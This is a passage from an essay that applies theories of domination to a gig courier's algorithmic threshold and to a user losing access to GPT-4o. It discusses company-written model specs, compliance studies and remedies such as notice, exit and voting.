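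Anthropic and OpenAI let anyone copy Claude's constitution and the Model Spec, but each company alone decides which version it trains its models on. Anthropic says it expects to revise the constitution and that it asks Claude models for their views. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, compared their answers with the Model Spec and changed some passages. This gave the people surveyed some influence, but OpenAI chose the questions and which answers to act on. The documents have the same weakness as the developers' safety promises, because the company that wrote them can change them.

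Researchers have also tested how closely models follow their developers' documents. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from these documents. They used each developer's own models as judges, so that a company couldn't object to an outsider's interpretation, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percentage points between developers. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues wrote scenarios that made a model choose between two values, such as honesty and kindness, and gave them to 12 models. The models' responses differed sharply in more than 70,000 scenarios. OpenAI's models were also much more likely to break the Model Spec in scenarios where they disagreed with each other.

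The companies have since replaced those models, so the exact figures are out of date. But the pattern in Zhang and colleagues' results is likely to last, because two models trained on the same text can give different but reasonable answers when its principles conflict. A published document is probably most reliable for easy questions, where Ana hardly needs it, and it will help her less when she asks whether to forgive her former husband.

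### What each view would change

On the known-rules view, Mara and Ana both need notice and stable terms, and someone other than the company to enforce them. Mara's firm should have to announce a new threshold well in advance and keep it for a fixed period. Regulators can enforce the Platform Work Directive's duty to inform with fines, but Lovett would presumably want the directive to specify a number of days. Altman's promise of "plenty of notice" didn't specify a number and had no outside enforcer, so OpenAI could decide that fifteen days was plenty. A contract that guaranteed access to each model for a year would make OpenAI's power over Ana less arbitrary, even if OpenAI wrote all the terms.

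Notice matters much less on the likelihood view, because knowing about your options doesn't in itself give you more of them. If Mara learns on Monday that the threshold will be 95% in two weeks, she will still have the same choice between heavy parcels and lost shifts when the day comes. Notice helps her only if she can use it, for example to find another job. Carter and Kramer would therefore often favour exit. The directive lets workers take their ratings to another platform, and if this reduced the cost of changing firms from 200 to 30, a flexible courier would add 3 points for her present employer instead of 15. Ana can export her conversations but not the model. She would have more options if OpenAI published its weights or licensed another company to run it. Guaranteed access for several years would also help, as long as OpenAI was likely to honour the guarantee.

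On the rank view, Mara's complaint is more serious than Ana's. Dan, or whoever now sets the threshold, still gives Mara orders, and a firm that can set a different threshold for each courier can favour some over others without their knowing. Kolodny's principles seem to favour the same terms for everyone in Mara's position. They also seem to favour the kind of contestation the directive requires, in which a person with authority has to give Mara reasons and hear hers. A review in which a clerk reads out the program's result would not be enough. Nobody at OpenAI gives Ana orders, and on Kolodny's account a company can't be her superior. He might be more troubled by the people who ridiculed GPT-4o's users online for grieving over it.

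Pettit would want the people subject to the terms to share in setting them, and those who lose a vote to be protected by a right to contest the result. A right to be consulted wouldn't be enough for Mara, because the firm could hear her objections and still set the threshold at 95%. The couriers would need a vote that the firm couldn't overrule, and the five with children to collect would need some way to appeal if the flexible five and a manager outvoted them. The firm would also have less control over Mara if she could easily leave, and Pettit accepts that easy exit reduces domination.

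A vote would do little for Ana. If ChatGPT's users had voted in January 2026 on whether OpenAI should keep paying to run GPT-4o, those who still chose the model would almost certainly have lost. Some of the other users might have voted to retire it because they thought it was dangerous. Ana could reasonably call losing the model tough luck if an independent body had heard from users like her and from the bereaved families, and had been able to make OpenAI wait. Instead, OpenAI, which profited from her habit, decided when to retire the model.
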